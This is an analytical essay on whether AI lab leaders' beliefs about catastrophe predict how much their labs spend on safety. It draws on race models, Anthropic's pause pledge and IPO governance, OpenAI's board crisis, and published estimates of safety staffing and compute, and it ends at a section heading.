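The bracket simplifies to $(1-r) - p(s-r)$. Substituting for $p$ and differentiating with respect to $s$ gives

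$$\frac{dU}{ds} = -kV + Ld\left[\tfrac{1}{2} - 2k(s-r)\right]$$

and setting this to zero gives the leader's best choice:

$$s - r = \frac{1}{4k} - \frac{V}{2Ld}$$

For a given rival, a higher $d$ means a higher $s$. But the lab never wants to exceed its rival's share by more than $1/(4k)$, which is 25 percentage points when $k = 1$. Beyond that gap, each extra point of safety raises the less careful rival's chance of winning so much that the total risk of catastrophe goes up.

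Now suppose $k = 1$ and $V/L = 0.02$, so a catastrophe is fifty times as bad as winning is good. The table gives the share of compute the leader would then spend on safety.

| Probability of catastrophe with no safety work ($d$) | Leader expects the rival to spend 5% | Leader expects the rival to spend 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 43% |
| 1.0 | 29% | 44% |

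Suppose one leader has $d = 0.2$ and thinks the rival spends 20% on safety, while another has $d = 0.5$ and thinks the rival spends 5%. The first chooses to spend 40% and the second 28%. If an interviewer asked them for the overall chance of catastrophe, allowing for both labs' safety work, the first would say about 15% and the second about 44%. The second leader gives about three times the probability but spends 12 percentage points less, and would still spend less than 40% even if certain that AI without safety work leads to disaster.

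Raising $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5 adds only three percentage points to the share, while expecting the rival to devote 5% to safety instead of 20% lowers it by fifteen. A survey that covered leaders' beliefs about catastrophe but not about their rivals could therefore rank the labs in the wrong order. This error is quite likely in practice, because someone who thinks the other labs are reckless has reason both to fear catastrophe and to hurry.

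The best share for safety also depends on things other than how dangerous a leader thinks AI is. If the calmer leader valued winning five times as much, with $V/L = 0.1$, the best share would fall from 40% to 20%. If that leader instead thought safety work slowed the lab twice as much, with $k = 2$, it would fall to 27.5%.

The example has only two labs and a single decision. It assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, that safety work never improves the product, and that the last point of safety is worth as much as the first. It also takes the rival's safety share as given, so it cannot describe two labs that both follow the formula. If both leaders put $d$ above 4%, each would want to be more careful than the other, until both labs spent everything on safety and built nothing. If both put it below 4%, they would end up spending nothing on safety. The example shows that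 believing in catastrophe can either raise or lower safety spending, but its numbers are not estimates for a real lab.

### Published models of the race

In the best-known model of this kind, the leader's belief about catastrophe has no separate role. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes $n$ teams that each draw a skill level at random between 0 and $\mu$ and then choose a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability $s$, that team's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. If the AI succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the winner. If it ends in disaster, every team gets 0. At $e = 0$ a team does not mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

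When no team knows how skilled anybody is, including itself, each chooses

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $\mu = 1$ and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so disaster strikes half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and disaster strikes four times out of five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and five choose 0.4. Information makes matters worse. For two fully hostile teams with $\mu = 1$, the formulas put the probability of disaster at two thirds once each team knows its own skill, against one half when nobody knows anything.

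Every team in this model fully understands the danger but still skimps on safety. The severity of a disaster affects their choices through enmity, $e$, which measures how bad losing to a rival is compared with a disaster. Leaders take less care as $e$ rises, so coming to see extinction as much worse than losing makes them more careful, while coming to see a rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction makes them less careful. Lab leaders often express fear of both extinction and a rival's victory in the same speech.

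*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses budgets more directly, by modelling firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, each firm shifts resources towards speed as more firms enter. Past a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for the firm that gets there. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. On this account, a leader can expect AGI to do more harm than good to both the lab and the world, and still keep building it.

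Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI's arrival, but it can make that AGI less dangerous when the number of firms is below that critical number and more dangerous when it is above. A well-funded lab with few rivals might increase its safety budget even if its leader's beliefs don't change.

Economists disagree on whether enough danger would stop such a race. The standard advice is to delay an irreversible investment that may fail badly, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which waiting loses its appeal because second place is worth little. The players in that model race as if there were no risk of catastrophe, however large the catastrophe would be. By contrast, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which racing continues indefinitely if the risk is low but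 cannot if it is high.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, helps to explain how both conclusions are possible. It gives two players a choice between building and pausing. If neither builds, nothing happens. Whoever builds first gains $W$ if the AI is safe, and everyone loses $D$ if it is not, which happens with probability $q$. A player whose rival pauses does better to pause too once the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, that is, once

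$$q > \frac{W}{W+D}$$

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold for pausing is a 10% chance of doom, and it falls to 1% if doom is ninety-nine times as bad. Musk and Amodei have both given estimates of 10% or higher, so on these assumptions each should be willing to pause if he were sure everyone else would.

If a player's rival keeps building, pausing leaves the chance of doom unchanged and gives up the chance of winning, so building is better for any $q$ below 1. But the essay notes that if the loser's AI could also cause the catastrophe, a high enough risk can make pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. That assumption seems fairly realistic, since a lab that comes second by a few months would still have a very dangerous system.

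Without that exception, catastrophe beliefs should affect what leaders would agree to much more than what they do alone. A worried leader and an indifferent one might set similar safety budgets while competing but respond differently to a proposed binding limit. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, rather than purely out of public spirit. Fear may therefore affect a lab's lobbying but have little effect on the share of its resources that goes to safety.

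### Slowing down without spending more on safety

A leader who wants to reduce the risk can also slow the lab down, perhaps without changing the share of compute that goes to safety. Gan models three labs that divide their compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. He fixes the safety share at 5% and lets each lab choose its capability share. The labs race through what he calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, they put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the pace that is best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to about 6%, with the safety share still at 5%.

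Raising the share of compute spent on safety without limiting the pace of capability research lowers the risk of catastrophe far less. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 10% of its compute on safety, the labs raise capability research from 50% to about 59% by taking compute from serving customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 67.5%. When the requirement is 25%, they put all the remaining compute into capability research and serve no customers, and the probability falls to 53.6%. Making safety research more productive also leads the labs to race faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

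In this model, a worried leader who acts alone gives up the lab's chance of leading and reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If a lab almost stops capability research, its rivals cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Gan's labs have little reason to do this. Each would accept another month of delay only if it cut the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the takeoff period) by 0.083, which at this level of danger lowers the probability of catastrophe by about two percentage points. If the three labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a cut one thirty-third as large. The wish to win accounts for more than nine-tenths of the 0.083, and impatience and disregard for the danger to the other labs account for the rest.

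Gan also runs a scenario in which the race carries a 25% probability of catastrophe. Comparing it with the earlier scenario cannot show how a lab behaves when its leader becomes more worried, because Gan adjusts how strongly labs want to win until they again choose 50%. He therefore assumes the same racing behaviour at both levels of danger. His inputs are also judgments, mostly from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he warns that they are not estimates of catastrophe risk.

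### Taking compute from customers or from research

A lab that spends more compute on safety must take it from another use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a single lab under a regulator who limits how much service customers may lose and how long any new capability may be delayed. Taking compute from customers leaves the lab's pace of development unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but delays all the benefits customers would get from the finished AI.

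Whether compute for safety should come only from customers or also from capability research depends on the share of compute that customers would use after the takeoff period. Above 63.5%, it should all come from customers, because they would lose a great deal if takeoff finished late. Below that, capability research should contribute too. The threshold stays the same when the assumed probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 25%, or even to 5%, because a greater danger raises the value of safety compute by the same proportion whichever source it comes from.

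A leader's belief about catastrophe does affect how much risk reduction they can expect from safety compute. Under Gan's main limit on lost services, a lab could devote about 15% of its compute to safety throughout, or start with more than a third and taper off. The second plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder scenario. A leader who believes the higher figure can therefore expect more than twice the reduction, in percentage points, for the same loss of services. When the only competitive pressure is a deadline that stands in for a rival, greater fear of catastrophe again goes with higher safety spending.

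The threshold shifts with the share of compute that a lab already devotes to research. When that share is high, slowing research loses less time. Gan finds that above about 64%, taking compute from capability research sets a lab back less than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use. From Anthropic's stock-market registration documents, he calculates that at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to something other than paying customers. Those figures include free users, internal use and some safety work, so Anthropic's true research share may be below 64%. Estimates he cites for OpenAI put research and development at about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

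These results describe what a regulator should want. A lab that chose for itself might protect both its customers and its research, and a leader's fear of catastrophe would not help predict whether customers or research would lose out.

### The case for careful labs staying in the race

In a November 2026 essay, Amodei explained why he is building a technology he considers dangerous. According to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also argued for slowing down and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

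Most of these reasons concern rivals, rewards and how well safety work succeeds. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes an earlier essay from September in which Amodei estimated that one or two extra years spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk". A leader who believes that has a strong reason to pay for safety research, but one with the same estimate of the danger and no confidence in the research does not.

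RogerDearnaley put numbers on the argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of winning the race, staying in it raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. Under these assumptions, staying is better, even though it leaves a one-in-three risk of disaster.

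The calculation depends on the other labs behaving the same way whether Anthropic stays or goes. If its presence makes everyone hurry, and this lowers each lab's chance of a good outcome by seven percentage points, the advantage disappears. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its benefits are easy to overestimate. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that when a firm credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors slow down too.

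Amodei thinks Anthropic's presence also makes other labs more careful, which he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so encourages other labs to race as well as to be more careful.

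If the rival in the two-lab example copied one tenth of any increase in the lab's safety share, the best gap between them would widen by 5.6 points, because part of the lab's spending would also make its rival safer. That is nearly twice the effect of raising $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5. So Amodei's belief that others follow good examples gives him a better reason to spend on safety than a somewhat greater fear of catastrophe would.

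### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

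The change concerned a pledge to pause and did not set how much staff, compute or money would go to safety. It is still hard to explain if fear alone predicts conduct. Amodei kept warning of large dangers, and by September he said his position on slowing down had hardened. Over the same year, his company loosened its commitment to pause on its own and called for shared limits. The race models would predict this combination from a worried leader with rivals close behind.

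A leader who mainly wanted to protect the business might do the same. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the reading that Amodei's September essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering, although he chose to take Amodei at his word. He also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw the essay as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day its training delay became known, so investors did not obviously see the delay as a sacrifice, though one day's trading can have many causes.

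Mowshowitz makes a more careful criticism, that Amodei "has to take this position" because no other view would justify Anthropic's strategy. The position is that good management and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Amodei's estimates are weaker evidence because he has an interest in this conclusion and supplies both the chance that his own lab succeeds and the chance that the others do, though his interest doesn't make the conclusion false. If the heads of five labs each believed that their own lab had an 80% chance of a good outcome and the others had 60%, at least four of them would be wrong, and all five would feel obliged to stay in the race.

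By the argument from comparison, a lab also never has to stop while it remains more careful than the others. The argument works as well with chances of 20% and 10% as with 80% and 60%. Amodei, however, says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely, whatever its rivals were doing. The lab would act the same way under either rule until its fear of catastrophe passed some level, after which it would carry on under the first rule and close its frontier programme under the second. A forecaster who knew Amodei's exact estimate of the chance of catastrophe would still have to guess which rule he would follow.

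## Who decides what a lab spends on safety?

Whichever rule Amodei would follow matters only if he has the power to act on it. A board, an owner, a supplier or the staff might stop him, or the leader of any other lab. Researchers measure this freedom only roughly, by how much corporate outcomes vary with who is chief executive (the CEO effect). Nearly all of their studies use listed companies, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all started as private ones.

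### Private and listed firms in Sweden

Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2022), in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, made the first large comparison of CEO effects in the two kinds of firm. It covers 1,501 private and 178 listed Swedish firms from 1997 to 2013, all with at least 250 employees. In Sweden, both private and listed firms report certified accounts to the government, and employment records show who ran each firm. The paper counts as private any firm whose shares do not trade on an exchange. The owner may be a family, a parent company or the state, which owns the power company Vattenfall, an example the paper gives.

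There were good reasons to expect chief executives to have either more or less influence in private firms than in listed ones. Those at private firms don't have to please analysts every quarter, face fewer rules on disclosure and board oversight, and can wait longer for results, which should give them more influence. But they often have much of their own wealth in the firm, which makes them cautious, and they find it harder to raise money. A private firm may also have one or two owners who can block a chief executive's decisions, which the scattered shareholders of a listed firm rarely manage to do.

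| Outcome and sample | CEO effect, private firms | CEO effect, listed firms |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets, all firms | 23.8% | 16.6% |
| Return on assets, 174 matched pairs | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| Profit before interest and tax, all firms | 18.9% | 10.9% |
| Return on assets, above-median assets | 23.5% | 20.6% |
| Return on assets, below-median assets | 24.2% | 11.8% |
| Return on assets, above-median employees | 23.9% | 14.3% |
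| Return on assets, below-median employees | 24.1% | 18.9% |

The effect was larger in private firms in every comparison, including the one that paired firms of similar size and profitability in the same industry. The absolute differences between leaders were also larger in private firms, where one standard deviation of the chief executives' contribution was about 6.7 percentage points of return on assets, compared with 5.0 points in listed firms.

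The result is hard to extend to AI labs because it depends on how firm size is measured. The gap between private and listed firms shrinks to three points among firms with more assets but widens to nearly ten among firms with more employees. A forecaster could use the same study to argue that being listed hardly matters for a very large company or that it matters a great deal.

Quigley and colleagues could not establish why the effect differed. The private firms had less spare cash, more debt and lower scores for strategic risk, all of which should have limited their leaders' influence. Those leaders may still have had more freedom to act, or they may have differed more in ability. Luck that lasts for a leader's whole tenure may also vary more among firms that depend on a few products, and Fitza thinks such luck inflates estimates of leaders' effects.

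Profit is a poor guide to safety budgets. A lab could move 5% of its staff from product work to safety with no visible change in its return on assets, and a popular new model could double its profit without changing the share of resources that goes to safety. The Swedish sample also leaves out firms that had only one chief executive during the period, because the method needs at least two to separate the leader's effect from the firm's. That rule would exclude Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, none of which has changed its leader.

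### Who owns the labs now

Of the five labs in the table below, only OpenAI is neither publicly traded nor part of a publicly traded company. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) called it the first major frontier developer to go public, but that is true only if labs inside larger companies are excluded. Google listed in 2004 and Facebook, now Meta, in 2012. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI may follow in 2027, when its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

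| Lab | Status in late 2026 | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unlisted company | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | Listed company | A trust elects most directors; seven founders hold 50.1% of other votes |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, a listed company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's votes |
| Meta | Listed company | Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% |
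| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | Elon Musk |

The Swedish study compared different firms and did not follow any firm through a listing, so its matched figures don't measure how an executive's influence changes when a firm lists. Applying them literally to Anthropic would mean cutting the estimate of Amodei's influence by two fifths on the day it listed, even though the listing came with a special share that gave him and his co-founders a majority of ordinary votes.

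Quigley and his co-authors expected concentrated ownership to restrain chief executives. It probably does when the controlling owner is someone else, but at Meta and SpaceX the chief executive holds the controlling votes.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board has gone further than any other in overruling the head of a frontier lab. In November 2023 a non-profit controlled the company, and the board had a duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, who was both chief executive and a director, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

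Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. It offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take them unless the board resigned. Many of them stood to lose money, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Within five days Altman was on his way back, and three of those four directors left the board.

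The evidence is mixed on whether Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI was a fight over safety, as people often describe it. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be right, because inaccurate information about safety could itself have damaged the board's trust in him. Neither account attributes the dismissal to a disagreement over how many people or how much compute safety work should get.

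OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for anyone else. A forecaster who had read only the company's charter would have overestimated the board's power.

In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, then held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors whatever the size of its stake, and one of its committees can require safeguards for a model or halt its release. The committee's powers might force OpenAI to spend more on testing a particular model, but management still decides how to divide staff and compute for the year.

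Altman can change that division quickly. In late 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, he declared a "code red", according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*. OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents, and encouraged employees to switch temporarily to improving ChatGPT. Because a competitor prompted the move, Google's release schedule would have been more useful for predicting it than Altman's views on extinction.

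### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, and they designed a different check for their own company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the trust can elect and remove the directors who hold a majority of the board's authorised seats.

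The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. A spokesperson said so in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the prospectus. The trustees would have to choose directors willing to dismiss him or to insist on a larger safety budget.

A majority of authorised seats is also not always a majority of sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the board six weeks before the listing. The trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one of them empty, so it had three directors on the board. The other three were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and a director elected by investors. If the trust's directors had voted together for more safety spending and the others had opposed it, Amodei could have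 decided the matter, because the chief executive breaks ties.

The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likened the arrangement to those at Meta and SpaceX. But Amodei needs the support of three other founders to use the share, because each of the seven has one vote on how to cast its votes (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Each founder also holds a nearly equal amount of ordinary stock, between 241 and 245 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. To predict what Anthropic will do from what its leaders believe, a researcher would need to survey all seven founders.

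Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust would run the company only after enough founders had left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety. Before the prospectus came out, Loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and supposed that any such mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement. That agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much opposition the trustees could withstand.

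Anthropic's corporate backers have invested heavily in the company but have few votes. Alongside the public offering, Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of stock, and five other companies, including Microsoft, agreed to buy another $6 billion. These shares generally carry no votes, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but its job offers helped defeat the board. Two weeks later, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the design of its trust, told TheWrap that she thought the same thing could happen at Anthropic.

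### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each, so a board that put 2% of the company's resources into safety and one that put in 20% could both claim to have struck the balance.

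Outsiders who bear the risk can't challenge that claim in court, because Delaware law lets only stockholders sue over the balance. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. There is little precedent for this, because the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

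Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company might delay or abandon opportunities. It also acknowledges that it may fail to achieve its purpose and that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

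These warnings allow Anthropic to give up profit for safety without promising that it will. Companies list as many risks as they can in a prospectus because investors who were warned find it harder to sue. The prospectus also describes capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing", which implies that shareholders will seldom have to choose between them. It may be another statement tailored to its audience. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

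Mowshowitz also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Yet in November Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model. Observer lists operating expenses, computing, infrastructure and staff among the planned uses of the money, but these categories are broad enough to fit almost any share of spending on safety.

The Los Angeles Times column says public shareholders will have no voice at all, but holders of ordinary stock have 49.9% of the general vote. That can never become a majority while the founders vote their share the other way. Shareholders can also sell, and a lower share price would make employees' stock worth less and new capital more expensive. Investors could therefore make safety spending more painful for Amodei without winning a vote. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in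 June that some investors might discount the stock because of Anthropic's public-benefit duties. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Investors may still have applied a discount, because nobody knows what shares in an ordinary company with the same business would have fetched.

### Labs inside larger companies

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but Sundar Pichai and Alphabet's board decide what resources he has. Suppose Google DeepMind used a third of Alphabet's AI compute and gave 6% of that to safety. Safety would then get 2% of Alphabet's AI compute. If Pichai moved chips to search and cloud customers until Google DeepMind had a quarter, safety's share would fall to 1.5%, even if Hassabis changed nothing. Hassabis's beliefs about the risk of catastrophe might help predict how much of Google DeepMind's compute goes to safety, but Pichai's priorities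 would matter as much for how much of Alphabet's does.

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they did not want a single company to control very powerful AI. Google turned them down in 2021. The dispute was about control rather than a budget, but it shows that Google could overrule the lab's leaders.

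No shareholder proposal can pass at Meta if Zuckerberg opposes it. For years the company resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reported. Outsiders therefore made the company pay even though they could not outvote Zuckerberg. But a company pays for harm after it has happened, so payment is not much use against a catastrophe that nobody survives.

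Musk's position is similar. SpaceX's listing concentrated power in his hands, and xAI had given up its public-benefit status in 2024. Nobody can outvote Musk or Zuckerberg, but both still have to compete with other labs. Their beliefs therefore may not predict the share of resources their labs spend on safety any better than Hassabis's beliefs predict Google DeepMind's, even though he has less freedom from owners.

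### Chips and people

Even a chief executive with voting control has to pay for computing power. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between 2026 and 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by some point in 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Once all the capacity is in place, the SpaceX agreement will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. That is more than half of Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

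The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments at $475 billion, most of which the company cannot cancel, while Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. The two figures probably cover different contracts or periods.

Compute bills of this size affect safety's share of money and its share of compute differently. Anthropic has to earn enough to pay them, which gives it a reason to serve more customers and keep its models competitive. But an agreement to buy capacity does not by itself determine what Anthropic runs on it. Amodei could give safety researchers more chips tomorrow by taking them from other work. If customer demand fell, Anthropic would still have to pay for the unused capacity, and safety experiments could use it at little extra cost. A commercial setback might therefore raise safety's share of compute while leaving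 less money to hire safety researchers.

The suppliers gain when Anthropic buys more chips and cloud services, whatever it uses them for. They have no obvious reason to care what share goes to safety, unless spending more on safety slows Anthropic's growth and hurts their sales. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic through xAI, so Musk might one day prefer to keep SpaceX's computing capacity for his own use.

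Skilled researchers are also scarce, and they can leave. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the prospectus, says Anthropic considers its mission an advantage in recruiting and warns that drifting from it could damage the company's culture. If Amodei cut safety work sharply, he might lose people who also build the models. At a lab that hired few people for their concern about safety, a similar cut might cause almost no departures. Even worried employees have mixed motives when much of their pay is in stock. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive, whose return protected the value of their shares.

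A shortage of qualified researchers also limits how fast a willing leader can expand safety work. Suppose a lab employs 100 safety researchers at $1 million each, and its chief executive becomes more worried and doubles the budget to $200 million. Recruiters can find only 20 more qualified people, and competition for them raises everyone's pay to about $1.67 million. If the lab's total spending and headcount stay the same, safety's share of spending doubles, but its share of staff rises by only a fifth.

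## What counts as safety spending when safety work also improves the product?

To calculate the share of a lab's spending that goes to safety, we must first decide which work counts as safety. Accountants settled the equivalent question for factories long ago. When a manufacturer buys a machine that will last ten years, accounting rules require it to record the price as capital spending. An auditor can check the invoice and inspect the machine, and other firms classify their machines the same way.

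Firms can still misclassify spending when accounting rules define the categories. In 2002 the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as capital spending, which inflated its profits. But its internal auditors could show that the entries were wrong, because the rules required those costs to be recorded as expenses.

No accounting rule defines what counts as AI safety spending. Listed companies have to report what they spend on research and development, but not how much of that goes to safety. Anthropic could classify a project to make its model Claude more truthful as safety work one year and as product development the next without breaking any accounting rule.

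### The published figures

Outsiders have three recent figures, one on people and two on compute, but none on money. The compute figures include inference, which means running a model to produce answers or actions.

| Measure | Lab | Level | Out of what total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety staff, March 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together | 373 people, about 3.4% | More than 11,000 employees |
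| Compute for safety work, 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic | About 6% | Compute for AI research and development |
| Compute for monitoring, August 2026 | OpenAI | About 20% | Only the inference compute that the monitors cover |

The percentages for OpenAI and Anthropic in this table are shares of different totals and cover different kinds of work, so they don't show that OpenAI spends three times as large a share of its compute on safety as Anthropic.

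### Counting people

The headcount comes from Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The labs declined to give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. The column, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, lists 119 of the 373 safety staff as working at Anthropic.

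Glass.ai tried to count safety staff generously, including people who work on security and on chatbots' effects on mental health as well as on preventing misalignment. It also included people with generic job titles, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Some of these people may not be employees, in which case they add to the number of safety staff but not to total staff. Glass.ai probably missed others whose profiles do not mention safety.

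OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. Counting such work could raise the estimates considerably, even if Glass.ai found every full-time specialist. If the other 10,600 or so employees at the four labs each spent 7% of their time on safety, which is less than three hours of a forty-hour week, safety would take about 10% of all working time instead of 3.4%.

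Olson thinks the labs' refusal to publish numbers suggests that safety may not be the priority they claim. Their refusal is weak evidence, because the labs are secretive about most of what they do. Still, a lab with an impressive number would have had a good reason to give it to her.

### Counting publications

When labs don't disclose their safety spending, their published research can serve as a proxy. An independent analyst used a language model to classify 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, all published by 2025, as safety, capabilities or other, based only on their titles. The share classified as safety fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI, though the labs' margins of error overlapped or nearly did.

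Readers soon found problems with the count. It left out a separate blog where Anthropic puts many of its safety results. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its work.

The most serious objection is that labs rarely publish what they learn about making frontier models more capable. Suppose a lab has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and it publishes eight of each. Safety then makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its projects. If the lab publishes eight more capability projects the next year to advertise its coding tools, safety's share of publications falls to a third, even though staffing hasn't changed. The analyst accepted that something like this might explain the trend at Anthropic.

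### Anthropic's 6%

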